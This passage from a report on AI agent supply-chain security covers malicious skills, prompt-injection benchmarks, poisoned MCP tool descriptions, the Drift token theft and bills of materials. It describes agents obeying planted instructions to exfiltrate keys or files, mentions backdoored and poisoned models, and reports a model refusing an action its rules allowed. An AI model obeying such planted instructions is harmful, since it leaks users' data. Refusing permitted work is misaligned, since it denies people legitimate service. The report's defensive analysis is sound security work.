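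Even an install on a real user's computer did not necessarily lead to a theft. For most of July, the agent also had to open the setup guide or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. A few installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were still harmless. The number of victims could be far below 280,000, and nothing published so far gives a reliable estimate.

### How often agents obey a malicious skill

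*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents follow such instructions, which the skills.sh campaign does not show. The researchers tested the agent programs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They added malicious instructions to 23 skills for work such as editing documents and handling payments, and paired them with ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases. Each case ran in an isolated container. A second model then judged from the agent's output, files and command log whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had carried out the attacker's.

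In 76 cases, no agent should follow the instruction, which might be to encrypt the user's documents and send the password to a stranger. Whether an agent should follow the other 126 depended on context. For example, a skill for making presentations included an instruction to upload a backup of every edited file to "our central server", which leaks the files unless the company owns that server.

The researchers ran the context-dependent cases in three ways: with no rule about the action, with a system prompt rule forbidding it, and with one allowing it. The table shows how often eight of the models carried out the instruction. A high figure is good in the column where a rule allows the action, because carrying it out is then correct.

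| Model | No rule | Rule forbids it | Rule allows it | Always harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
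| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% | 42.7% |

Forbidding the action helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.2's rate fell by more than three quarters, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by less than four percentage points. An ideal agent would score 0% when the rule forbids the action and 100% when the rule allows it. The gap between the two scores was less than 30 points for every model tested, so the models were poor at applying the rule, whether it forbade or allowed the action.

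Opus 4.5 was the only model in the table to follow the instruction less often when a rule allowed it than when a rule forbade it. In examples from Schmotz and colleagues, it treated the permission as part of an attack because the system prompt and the skill mentioned the same unfamiliar server. That suspicion is reasonable, but it would frustrate a company that does back up its files to that server. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates in most columns, but some of its apparent caution may be a lack of ability, since it completed only 65% of users' tasks without a rule, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5.

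The paper's abstract gives attack success rates of up to 80%. The detailed results show no single-attempt rate that high, but attacks on Gemini 3 Flash using always-harmful instructions succeeded 83.3% of the time when only one of five attempts had to work. A real attacker gets many attempts because many people install the same skill.

Attacks succeeded more often when the skill's instructions included running a script that contained the harmful step. The success rate for context-dependent instructions rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it first. The attacker on skills.sh also relied on agents running scripts unread.

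The newest models in this test date from late 2025, and later ones may resist attacks better, but Schmotz and colleagues used simple attacks not tuned to any particular model. They recommend giving each skill only the access it needs and requiring authorisation for actions that affect the outside world. For a courier skill, the retailer could let the agent contact only the courier's address, a limit that works whether or not the model follows the rule in its prompt.

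### What a scanner can detect

A retailer could also have a model check each skill before installing it. Schmotz and colleagues tested this by asking seven models whether they would recommend a skill. Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 4.4% of those with a malicious instruction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini recommended 98.5% of the clean skills and 35.3% of the malicious ones.

Most of the skills Opus 4.5 flagged in a typical registry would be harmless, despite its seemingly low error rates, because few skills there are malicious. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. At Opus 4.5's error rates, a check of that collection would catch about 150 of them and also flag about 2,850 harmless skills. Only one flagged skill in 20 would be malicious, and somebody would have to examine them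 all. The percentages also fit a test of just 68 skills per group, in which case the false alarm rate is based on two harmless skills being flagged.

The share of malicious skills varies widely between registries. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and later 824 among more than 10,700. According to Bhardwaj, 335 of the first 341 came from a single campaign. A scanner's alarms would be correct much more often in a marketplace with such a high share of malicious skills.

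Screening skills is even harder when the right decision depends on context. When Schmotz and colleagues added a rule that allowed the suspicious instruction, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected every skill. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini approved 67.6%, but it had also approved a third of the malicious skills without any such rule. These models were at least given the company's rule, whereas a registry scans each skill once for everyone and can't tell which servers belong to which customer. For example, if a courier skill tells the agent to send every return form to an archive, only the retailer can say whether it has agreed to that.

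Harmless skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. Two of the three security companies whose audits appear on skills.sh disagreed about the real Paperclip project's skill for releasing new versions. Gen rated it safe on 19 March because it downloads from well-known services, while Snyk gave it a medium-risk warning the same day because it runs code downloaded from outside (skills.sh, 2026). Both descriptions are accurate. The fake skills also ran downloaded code, but they differed in who controlled the server it came from.

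Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* says that the registry hides skills from its rankings if an audit flags them as malicious. The fake Paperclip skills were on the trending list at several points in July, so the audits had apparently not flagged them. An auditor that checked them between 5 and 10 July would have been right to pass them, because they were still clean. Users who pinned the clean version would not have received the setup guide added later, but pinning would not have helped anyone who first installed the skill after 11 July.

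Formal checking takes a different approach. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, compares what a skill declares it needs with what its contents could access, on a scale of none, read, write and admin. Bhardwaj proves that, within the tool's model of how skills work, a skill that passes can't access more than it declares. He tested it on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills that he had assembled himself. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%. This score combines precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious skills flagged):

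F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With no false alarms, precision is 1, so recall must be 92.6%. The tool therefore found 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20.

The tool's guarantee covers a skill's access, not its author's intent. A returns skill that declares that it issues refunds could pass and then issue improper ones. Bhardwaj also reports that the more sophisticated part of the analysis, which traces data flows, caught nothing that a search for known patterns had missed. Many of the malicious skills he tested came from known campaigns, so a new attack with different wording might be more likely to evade the tool.

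Another option is to run the skill in an isolated environment and watch what it does, which is how Zenity Labs observed the credential theft. This doesn't require judging the skill's text, but a skill that is harmful only under certain conditions may do no harm during the test. The fake Paperclip skills might have passed if the test machine already had Paperclip installed and running.

### Descriptions from tool servers

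An agent can also receive instructions from tools it uses over the internet. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting such tools. A courier might run an MCP server that offers the returns agent a tool for printing labels. The courier writes the tool's description, and the server sends it to the agent. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model reads this description as trusted context. Whoever runs the server can therefore steer the agent through the description, even if the tool's code is harmless.

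Beurer-Kellner, one of the Skill-Inject researchers, and Marc Fischer demonstrated this in a security notice in 2025. They described their test tool as one that adds two numbers, but the description also included instructions for the agent to read private files, including a key for logging in to other computers, and send the contents to the tool as an extra input. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, followed the instructions. The model received the full description, but the window where the user approved the call did not show it.

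Skill-Inject gives some idea of how much a description adds, because skill descriptions also go into the system prompt. Schmotz and colleagues let the attacker write one sentence of the description as well as an instruction in the skill itself. Across three models, this raised the attack's average success rate from 26.1% to 43.7% in cases where a rule forbade the action. They suggest that the description makes the harmful step look like a normal part of the skill before the model considers the warning. They did not test tool servers, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

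A server can also change its descriptions after the retailer has approved them, much as the fake Paperclip skills changed after a harmless first week. The retailer can save the approved text and have its software reject any other version. This doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start, but most are short enough for a person to read before approving. For a handful of courier tools, the retailer could write the descriptions itself and ignore the server's. The courier could then influence the agent only through the tools' results, which the model has less reason to treat as instructions.

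## Access grants: the stolen tokens of the Drift chat agent

An agent that obeys a malicious skill or database record can still do only what its access grants allow. An attacker who steals the grants doesn't need to influence the agent. In August 2025, an attacker stole the access tokens of Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce databases of companies that used Drift.

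### How an agent gets access

Much business software grants access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited use of an account without sharing the password. Suppose the retailer buys its chat service from a vendor, and the service needs to read orders. An administrator clicks "connect", and the order system shows her the application's name and the access it requests. Each kind of access, such as "read orders" or "issue refunds", is called a scope.

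If she agrees, the order system issues tokens to the vendor's software. The software sends an access token with every request, and this token often expires within hours. A refresh token usually lasts much longer, and the software uses it to get new access tokens without asking her again.

The vendor has to store these tokens because the agent also works when the administrator is away. A vendor with a thousand customers therefore holds tokens for a thousand companies, perhaps all in one place. Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. A thief can use such a token to get into the order system without a password or second proof of identity, because the administrator already provided whatever was required when she approved the connection.

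Attackers can also target the approval itself. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) describes phone calls in which attackers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve an application disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools. The application could then read whatever those employees could read. Google confirmed that attackers breached one of its Salesforce databases this way in June 2025.

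### Acting as a user or under its own account

A scope usually covers a type of record. "Read orders" typically gives access to every order that the account behind the token can open, so the number of orders exposed depends on whose account it is.

Some agents act with their user's permissions, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does when it searches. Such an agent can open files unrelated to the request, and the logs may not show whether the employee or the agent opened them.

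Other agents have their own accounts. The retailer can give such an account narrow permissions, monitor its activity separately and close it without locking out a member of staff. But the agent has the same rights whoever is talking to it, so other software must check what each user may see. The returns agent needs its own account because customers have no accounts in the order database.

Drift had its own account in at least one customer's Salesforce database. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose website visitors could contact it through Drift, disabled a "Drift user account" after the theft. Cloudflare now advises companies never to connect a vendor through an administrator's account, because the vendor's token may then give access to everything the administrator can access.

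### From a code repository to customers' databases

The attack began months before any customer lost data. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains statements from Salesloft, the company behind Drift, and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. Mandiant found that the attacker had used GitHub access tokens and taken secrets stored in environment variables. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained the tokens for customers' connected systems.

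Salesloft does not explain how the attacker got the first GitHub tokens. It also does not explain how the attacker moved from GitHub to the cloud, though the stolen secrets are an obvious candidate.

The attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases, querying customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

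Salesloft was wrong when it first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly compromised.

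Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives figures of about 760 Salesforce databases and 1.5 billion records. The counts of organisations and databases are compatible, since one company can have several databases. Google described the organisations only as "potentially" affected, so some of the 700 may have had a token exposed without losing any data.

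According to Cloudflare, one of the victims, the attacker first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days, the attacker listed the types of record, counted them and checked Salesforce's limit on requests. After a pause of nearly 48 hours, the attacker counted the support cases again. On 17 August, the attacker switched to a different server, exported the text of the cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from other logs.

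Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after the theft of Cloudflare's data, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after that. An alarm for large exports might have alerted Cloudflare sooner, but the export was so quick that only an automatic block would have protected much of the data.

### What the attacker did not need

The attacker sent database queries straight to Salesforce with ordinary scripts, without manipulating Drift's model. Neither Google nor Salesloft reports any change to the model, its instructions or its answers. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. The chat agent mattered because hundreds of companies had connected their customer records to the same vendor in order to use it.

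Customers could have stopped the theft, the way it was carried out, by accepting Drift's tokens only from approved internet addresses. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published set of addresses, and the attacker used others, including exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. However, the attacker had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found a way to send the requests from there.

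### Secrets in the support records

Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers paste keys and logs into them when something breaks. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to do this, but it found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

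The evidence that such secrets gave the attacker access to other systems is weaker than the evidence for the first theft. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce database, the attacker tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare doesn't know its source, which may have been another Drift customer's records. The test does show that the attacker was trying out credentials.

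According to TechRadar, a member of the extortion group ShinyHunters told the news site BleepingComputer in November 2025 that the group had used secrets from the Drift theft to break into Gainsight, another vendor with access to customers' Salesforce data. Extortionists have an interest in seeming capable, so this claim needs independent support.

IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) describes a later victim, the delivery company Grubhub, which confirmed a breach and extortion demands in January 2026. BleepingComputer linked both to data from the Drift theft. According to IT Brew, the Drift attackers were reportedly not part of ShinyHunters, but TechRadar treats them as the same group. If they were separate, the stolen data probably passed from one group to the other.

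Secrets in stolen text are difficult to cancel. Salesloft could invalidate at once all the OAuth tokens it managed for its customers. A customer that had connected a system with its own API key had to revoke the key itself. If a password had been pasted into a support case, someone had to find it first. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew that such secrets stay valid until each affected company replaces them.

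Revoking a token doesn't recover data either. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, Salesloft assured customers that its AI agents would continue to work with the records they had already copied. If our retailer disconnected its chat vendor, the vendor's agent could likewise keep using the records it had copied.

### Two similar cases in 2026

In June 2026, attackers stole tokens from Klue, a platform that combines sales data with information about competitors. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises an account by Huntress, a security company that lost data. The attackers got in on 11 June with an old credential Klue had created for an integration it never finished. They added code to Klue's servers that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services, then used those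 tokens to copy customer records.

Huntress lost business contacts and price quotes. On 13 June it received a general alert from Klue that did not identify the affected customers, and three days later it received extortion emails. This case closely resembles the Drift theft because one vendor's stored tokens again gave access to many companies.

In the other case, an employee of Vercel, the company that runs skills.sh, used a work account to sign up for an AI office product from Context.ai. Vercel itself was not a customer. Context.ai says that the employee chose "Allow All" for the product's permissions, and that Vercel's settings apparently let one employee grant such broad access.

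An attacker breached Context.ai in March 2026 and probably took OAuth tokens, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Vercel (2026) says that the attacker used this access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. The attacker then reached other systems and decrypted customers' "non-sensitive" environment variables. "Non-sensitive" refers to how Vercel stores a variable, so any key that a customer had left under the ordinary setting could have been exposed.

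Neither case seems to have involved manipulating a model, but they suggest two checks the retailer could make in an afternoon: listing credentials that nobody uses any more, and finding out whether an employee can connect a new AI tool without an administrator's approval.

### The confused deputy

The attackers in these cases used stolen tokens themselves. In a confused deputy attack, an outsider instead gets a token's rightful holder to misuse it.

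Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler was allowed to write to a protected folder because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. When a user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the protected folder, the compiler overwrote the bills. The system allowed this because the compiler had permission to change the file, even though the user didn't, and nothing recorded whose authority the compiler was using for which purpose.

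A returns agent with its own account is in the same position as the compiler. A customer can't issue refunds but can ask an agent that can. If the customer persuades the agent to refund someone else's order, the order system receives a valid request from the right software. ForcedLeak was this kind of attack, because a stranger's text led the agent to use an employee's access.

Language models make the problem worse because the request can be hidden in anything they read. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces every tool-use attack it covers to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which roughly means giving an outsider's text the authority of the person the agent works for. One author did all the classification, so a second reader might have found exceptions. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add that developers often give agents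 broad permissions and long-lived credentials so the agents can finish their tasks. The agent then decides when to use them, and people may not notice a mistake until it is too late to reverse it.

Defences against one attack often do nothing against the other:

| Precaution | Stolen token | Confused deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the token only from the vendor's addresses | Blocks use from elsewhere | No effect |
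| Tokens that expire within minutes | Limits later use | Little effect |
| A model that resists prompt injection | No effect | Makes the attack harder |
| Approval by a person in the chat software | No effect, because the thief bypasses it | Can stop the action |
| Fewer rights | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Only the measure in the last row helps in both columns. Security engineers call it least privilege, the rule that a program should have no more access than its job requires.

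### Counting the records an agent can reach

Take a shop the size of the one in τ-bench, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Suppose the returns agent holds a token for the customer profiles and another for the orders. Someone has also connected it to a folder of 200 supplier contracts for a different project and forgotten about it. If the agent can use all its credentials in every conversation, its access is their union:

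access = profiles ∪ orders ∪ contracts = 500 + 1,000 + 200 = 1,700 records

The alternative is to allow only what the user, the agent's role and the current task all permit, which is the overlap of three sets:

access = user ∩ agent ∩ task

The table shows the result when a customer with two orders wants to return one, and when an employee asks the agent about the same return.

| Records | Customer asks | Employee asks |
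|---|---|---|
| Union of all credentials | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| The user may open | 3 | 1,700 |
| The agent's role allows | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The task needs | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap of all three | 2 | 2 |

When the agent acts for a customer, checking the user's rights cuts the records it can read from 1,700 to three (the profile and two orders), and the task limit removes only one more. The rights check removes none when the agent acts for an employee, so without a task limit, an injection in the return reason could make it read 1,500 records. Agents for staff therefore need task limits more than agents for customers do, although companies may be inclined to trust staff agents more.

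The task is also the hardest of the three sets to define. The retailer already keeps lists of what users and agents may open, but none records what a particular conversation is about. If the model decides what the task covers, an injection can widen it. For returns, ordinary software can decide instead, by having the customer pick an order from a menu and giving the agent access to that order alone. A request such as "find out why returns are rising" has no obvious limit.

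Where the retailer enforces the overlap also matters. If the chat software enforces it while holding a token for all 1,700 records, a tricked agent can reach only two records, but a thief who steals the token can reach all of them. It is safer for the order system to issue a new token for each conversation, valid for a few minutes and only for those two records. OAuth's token exchange extension supports this, and can also record in the token both the user and the agent acting for them.

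Even then, an intruder at the vendor could request narrow tokens for one customer after another. The order system can prevent most of this by issuing a token only when a customer has just logged in with the retailer itself.

Limits on actions work the same way. If the payment provider sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, an attacker who gets someone else's order refunded sends the money to that person. The attacker can still get improper refunds on their own orders, so the retailer also needs a cap on the amount or a check against the returns policy.

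### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Narrow access rights limit what an attack can reach. Another safeguard is to restrict which abilities an agent combines. In 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted text that lead the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

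The returns agent needs order records and has to read what customers write, so the retailer would have to remove the agent's ways of sending data to outsiders. It could limit the agent to replying in the logged-in customer's chat window, with no email tool, web requests or images from outside addresses. Closing every route is hard. Researchers got data out of Salesforce's agents through an image address, an email and a DNS lookup, and each fix left another route open.

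Willison's rule concerns stolen data, but an improper refund costs money even if no data leaves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the last ability, communicating externally, to include changing anything. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

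Our returns agent needs all three, so staff would have to approve its refunds, which is the work the retailer bought it to avoid. Many useful agents have the same problem, because answering email, booking travel and fixing code all involve reading strangers' text and then acting on private information. A retailer might compromise by letting software approve small refunds that meet fixed conditions and sending the rest to a person.

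An agent with only two of the abilities can still be unsafe. One that reads strangers' text and can publish on the retailer's website could do a lot of harm without access to private data.

### Checking the flow of data outside the model

CaMeL, the system from Google DeepMind and academic researchers that separates planning from reading, is more flexible. It lets an agent have all three abilities but controls which data may reach which action.

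Text in a database record can't add a step to CaMeL's program, but the program may need a value from that text. Suppose an employee asks the agent to email a customer about a refund, using whatever address the customer gives in the return reason. CaMeL records that the address came from a customer's text. If the retailer's policy allows emails only to addresses from a profile, the software would stop the message or ask the employee. This check doesn't depend on whether the model notices anything suspicious.

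In tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an unprotected agent, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the unprotected agent could do. Many companies could reasonably accept that, but the loss is greatest for tasks in which outside text has to determine what the agent does, as in Noma's demonstration.

The figure also leaves out the work of writing policies. A company has to decide for each tool which data may go where, and update those decisions as its tools change. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps requesting permission, and employees may start clicking "yes" without reading the prompts.

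A retailer with a narrow task can get much of the benefit with a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a pattern in which the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. The returns agent could choose between "show return status", "start a return" and "call a colleague", and ordinary software would do the rest. The agent would be hard to manipulate, but it couldn't judge whether a customer's story about a dented bottle makes sense.

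### Official guidance

Government advice has moved towards limits that don't rely on the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), describes language models as inherently confusable deputies. It warns that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to use ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, as well as trying to keep malicious text out.

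In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST proposed a project on how existing standards, including OAuth, could be used to identify agents, limit their rights and link their actions to the people who authorised them. NIST sought comments on the proposal in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which set no requirements for a retailer to follow.

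The specification for MCP, the standard for connecting tools, is more concrete. A tool server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass them on to other services. If the courier's label-printing server follows this rule, it needs its own token, and a thief who steals that token from the courier can't use it to issue refunds.

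## Bills of materials and legal duties along the chain

A company can't revoke a stolen token or remove a malicious package until it knows it has one. A bill of materials provides this knowledge in a structured list of a system's components, with their versions and origins. Manufacturers kept such lists for physical products long before software companies adopted them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that the lists should also cover AI models and the data they depend on.

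### What the formats record

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, are widely used formats for software bills of materials. Neither originally had proper fields for describing a dataset or a tuned model. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group with more than 90 participants extended SPDX. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, which became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024.

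Few of the fields are compulsory. The part for models has 20 fields, five of them required, and the part for datasets has 18, six of them required. (The two parts may share some fields.) Practitioners resisted early drafts that tried to cover everything, because most organisations don't keep such detailed information.

A valid SPDX record can contain almost no information about how a model was trained. The page for SPDX's *AI* profile sets two conditions for conformity, and both concern licences. A dataset can have its own entry, but the description of training goes into a single free-text field, *informationAboutTraining*. That field is optional, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a third-party listing.

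CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* demonstrates the other format with an invented text-to-speech model. The record gives the model's version, lists an earlier model as its "ancestor", and links to a separate entry for the training data. Software can follow these links to find every model built on a given base or dataset. But the dataset entry has only a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", with no hash, so the record would stay the same if someone replaced the files. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends hashing the entries of a dataset, because some datasets consist of links to files that other people can change.

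Both formats are still adding fields for agents. SPDX 3.1 is due to cover an agent's identity, capabilities and tuning history. CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, has fields for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs a person's approval. It also has a place to record what the agent actually does, so that an assessor can compare the agent's actions with its permissions.

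### A record for the returns agent

Suppose the retailer rents its foundation model, buys traces from a vendor and tunes the model through the developer's online service. The table gives a shortened record in plain words, with invented details.

| Field | Entry | Can the retailer fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Developer's name and dated version | Yes |
| Hash of the model's weights | Unknown | No, the developer keeps the file |
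| Pretraining data | "Public web pages and licensed text" | No, only the developer's summary |
| Ratings used in training | Unknown | No |
| Tuning run | 3 September, starting version, three passes over the data | Partly, the service hides some settings |
| Tuning data | 4,000 traces, vendor's name, hash | Yes |
| Model that produced the traces | Unknown | Only if the vendor discloses it |
| Packages | 64 packages with exact versions and hashes | Yes |
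| Skills | Courier return form, saved version, hash | Yes |
| System prompt | Version 18, hash | Yes |
| Data sources | Orders (customers and couriers can write), policy (staff only) | Yes |
| Permissions | Read one order per conversation, refund up to $50 | Yes |

Nearly all the gaps are in the rows about training. If the retailer downloaded an open model, it could fill in the hash of the weights, but usually not the pretraining data or the ratings.

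The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published its own recommended fields for AI systems in May 2026. Under this guidance, if a model's producer gives no version, the record's author should mark it as unknown, whereas a blank could also mean that nobody asked. The guidance also distinguishes the author of a record from the producer of a component, which matters here because the retailer would be writing about a model it did not make.

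### Five attacks against the record

The table shows how much such a record would help against one attack from each of five stages.

| Attack | Prevents it? | Detects it? | Speeds the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | No | No | Only if the developer names its datasets |
| Backdoored tuned model | No | Only if someone changed the file after hashing | Yes |
| Compromised package | Only if the installer enforces the list | Only after someone reports the package | Yes |
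| Malicious database record | No | No | A little |
| Stolen token | No | No | Yes |

If researchers found 250 poisoned documents in a public web archive next year, the retailer could learn from a record naming the archive that its model might have been trained on them. The warning would be weak, because many models train on the same archives and the developer's filters might have removed the documents. A useful record would identify the filtered dataset, and only the developer can supply that information.

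A backdoor that arrives in purchased traces passes every hash check, because the retailer trained on exactly the file that the vendor sold. When the vendor announces a problem, the retailer can use the record to see which of its models came from those traces and which saved copy predates them. OWASP also advises developers to record a checksum of the weights after training and compare it before each deployment. This would expose edits like those made with Microsoft's Lazarus technique, but only to someone who has the weights.

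Bills of materials work best for software packages. After the March attack, a retailer could have searched its bill of materials and learned within seconds whether it had LiteLLM 1.82.7, even if a framework had installed the library without the retailer's knowledge. To block the installation, the bill would have to serve as a lock file that the installer enforces. LiteLLM's own bill of materials might not have helped LiteLLM, because the compromised scanner ran in its build system and was not part of the finished product.

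The record lists the order database but not the thousands of rows in it, which change all day. Writing the entry may still help before any attack, because someone who has to note that customers can write to the database, and that the agent reading it can issue refunds, may decide to cap refunds.

After the Drift theft, companies had to work out which systems they had connected to Drift and what each connection could read. With a current list of permissions, they could have looked this up. The list should name each grant and its owner but never include the token, because anyone who stole the list could then use the tokens to access the connected systems.

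All of this assumes the record is current. Many companies would produce a new record with each software release, but a rented model, a skill or a permission can change between releases.

### How complete the records are

Evidence on completeness is thin, and most of it concerns model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limits. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite studies that found that over 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face lacked a complete card. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two datasets researchers have used for years, lack full disclosure of their sources.

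A large multinational software company tried filling in the SPDX fields between June and September 2024. Web scraping and public interfaces filled 40% of the fields for models from other companies. Someone would have to ask the supplier for the rest. The paper does not report how many models the team tried or whether the automatic entries were correct.

The paper's other results look better, but they measure whether the format has a suitable field for each item, not whether anyone has the information to put in it. The format could represent 13 of 14 items that the EU AI Act requires for registering or testing high-risk systems, and all 46 requirements that the researchers drew from eight earlier studies. One of the ten practitioners they interviewed, an engineer at a startup, said that documentation usually gets low priority there and described then spending a lot of time explaining things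 in person.

Closed models are unlikely to do better on training data, given that developers averaged 40 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index.

### What a company learns from its neighbours

Hopkins and colleagues showed that information loses accuracy as suppliers pass it on, even if each one answers every question. In their example of a hiring tool, one company's software reads scanned documents, a second extracts the text, a third predicts the quality of the candidate, and the employer's own model makes the recommendation. The employer has to explain a rejection but can examine only its own model. For the earlier steps, it relies on its supplier's explanation, which in turn relies on the explanation from the supplier before.

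An explanation here is an estimate of how much a small change in the application would change the score. Each company multiplies its own estimate by the one it receives. Suppose another year of experience truly raises the quality prediction by 0.6, and each point of quality raises the hiring score by 0.5. The true effect of the extra year is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the companies estimate 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the employer reports 0.20. Neither estimate is more than a fifth too low, but the result is a third too low.

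For a chain of d models, their exponential limit on the expected squared error has this form:

final error ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ × first error + K × (1 + C + C² + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

Each link can multiply the error it receives by up to C and add up to K. If C is 2 and both K and the first model's error are 1, the error is at most 1 for one model, 3 for two, 7 for three and 15 for four. C and K depend on the models, and the limit grows this steeply only if C is well above 1.

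To measure how the errors would affect a rejected applicant, the researchers also simulated how much the applicant would have to change the application to be accepted, using either the combined explanation or one computed with access to every model. The combined explanation consistently required a bigger change, and the difference grew as the chains became longer or wider. An employer could avoid relying on its suppliers' explanations by querying their models directly, but this can take hundreds or thousands of paid queries for each explanation.

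Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations would have to limit the length of the chain or demand more accuracy from suppliers as it grows.

A version number or a hash does not degrade like this, because each company can copy it exactly. Bills of materials are therefore most reliable for simple facts. Descriptions can degrade as the explanations in the study did. "We removed spam and some duplicates" can become "filtered for quality" at the next company and "clean data" at the one after that. CycloneDX 2.0 is supposed to help by recording who made each claim, the method and the degree of confidence.

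Records can also help a company learn about suppliers beyond its direct ones. If the trace vendor and the testing service both listed the models they use, the retailer could discover that they share one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, but not a bill of materials as such. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the voluntary G7 guidance could help companies meet some of the Act's duties.

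Under the EU AI Act, providers develop a model or system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, while deployers use a system in their work. A retailer that builds and uses its own returns agent is both a provider and a deployer, but one that rents a finished agent is only a deployer.

| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
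| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test it against attacks, report serious incidents and secure it | The same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Protect it against poisoning, among other things, and agree with suppliers on what information they will share | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
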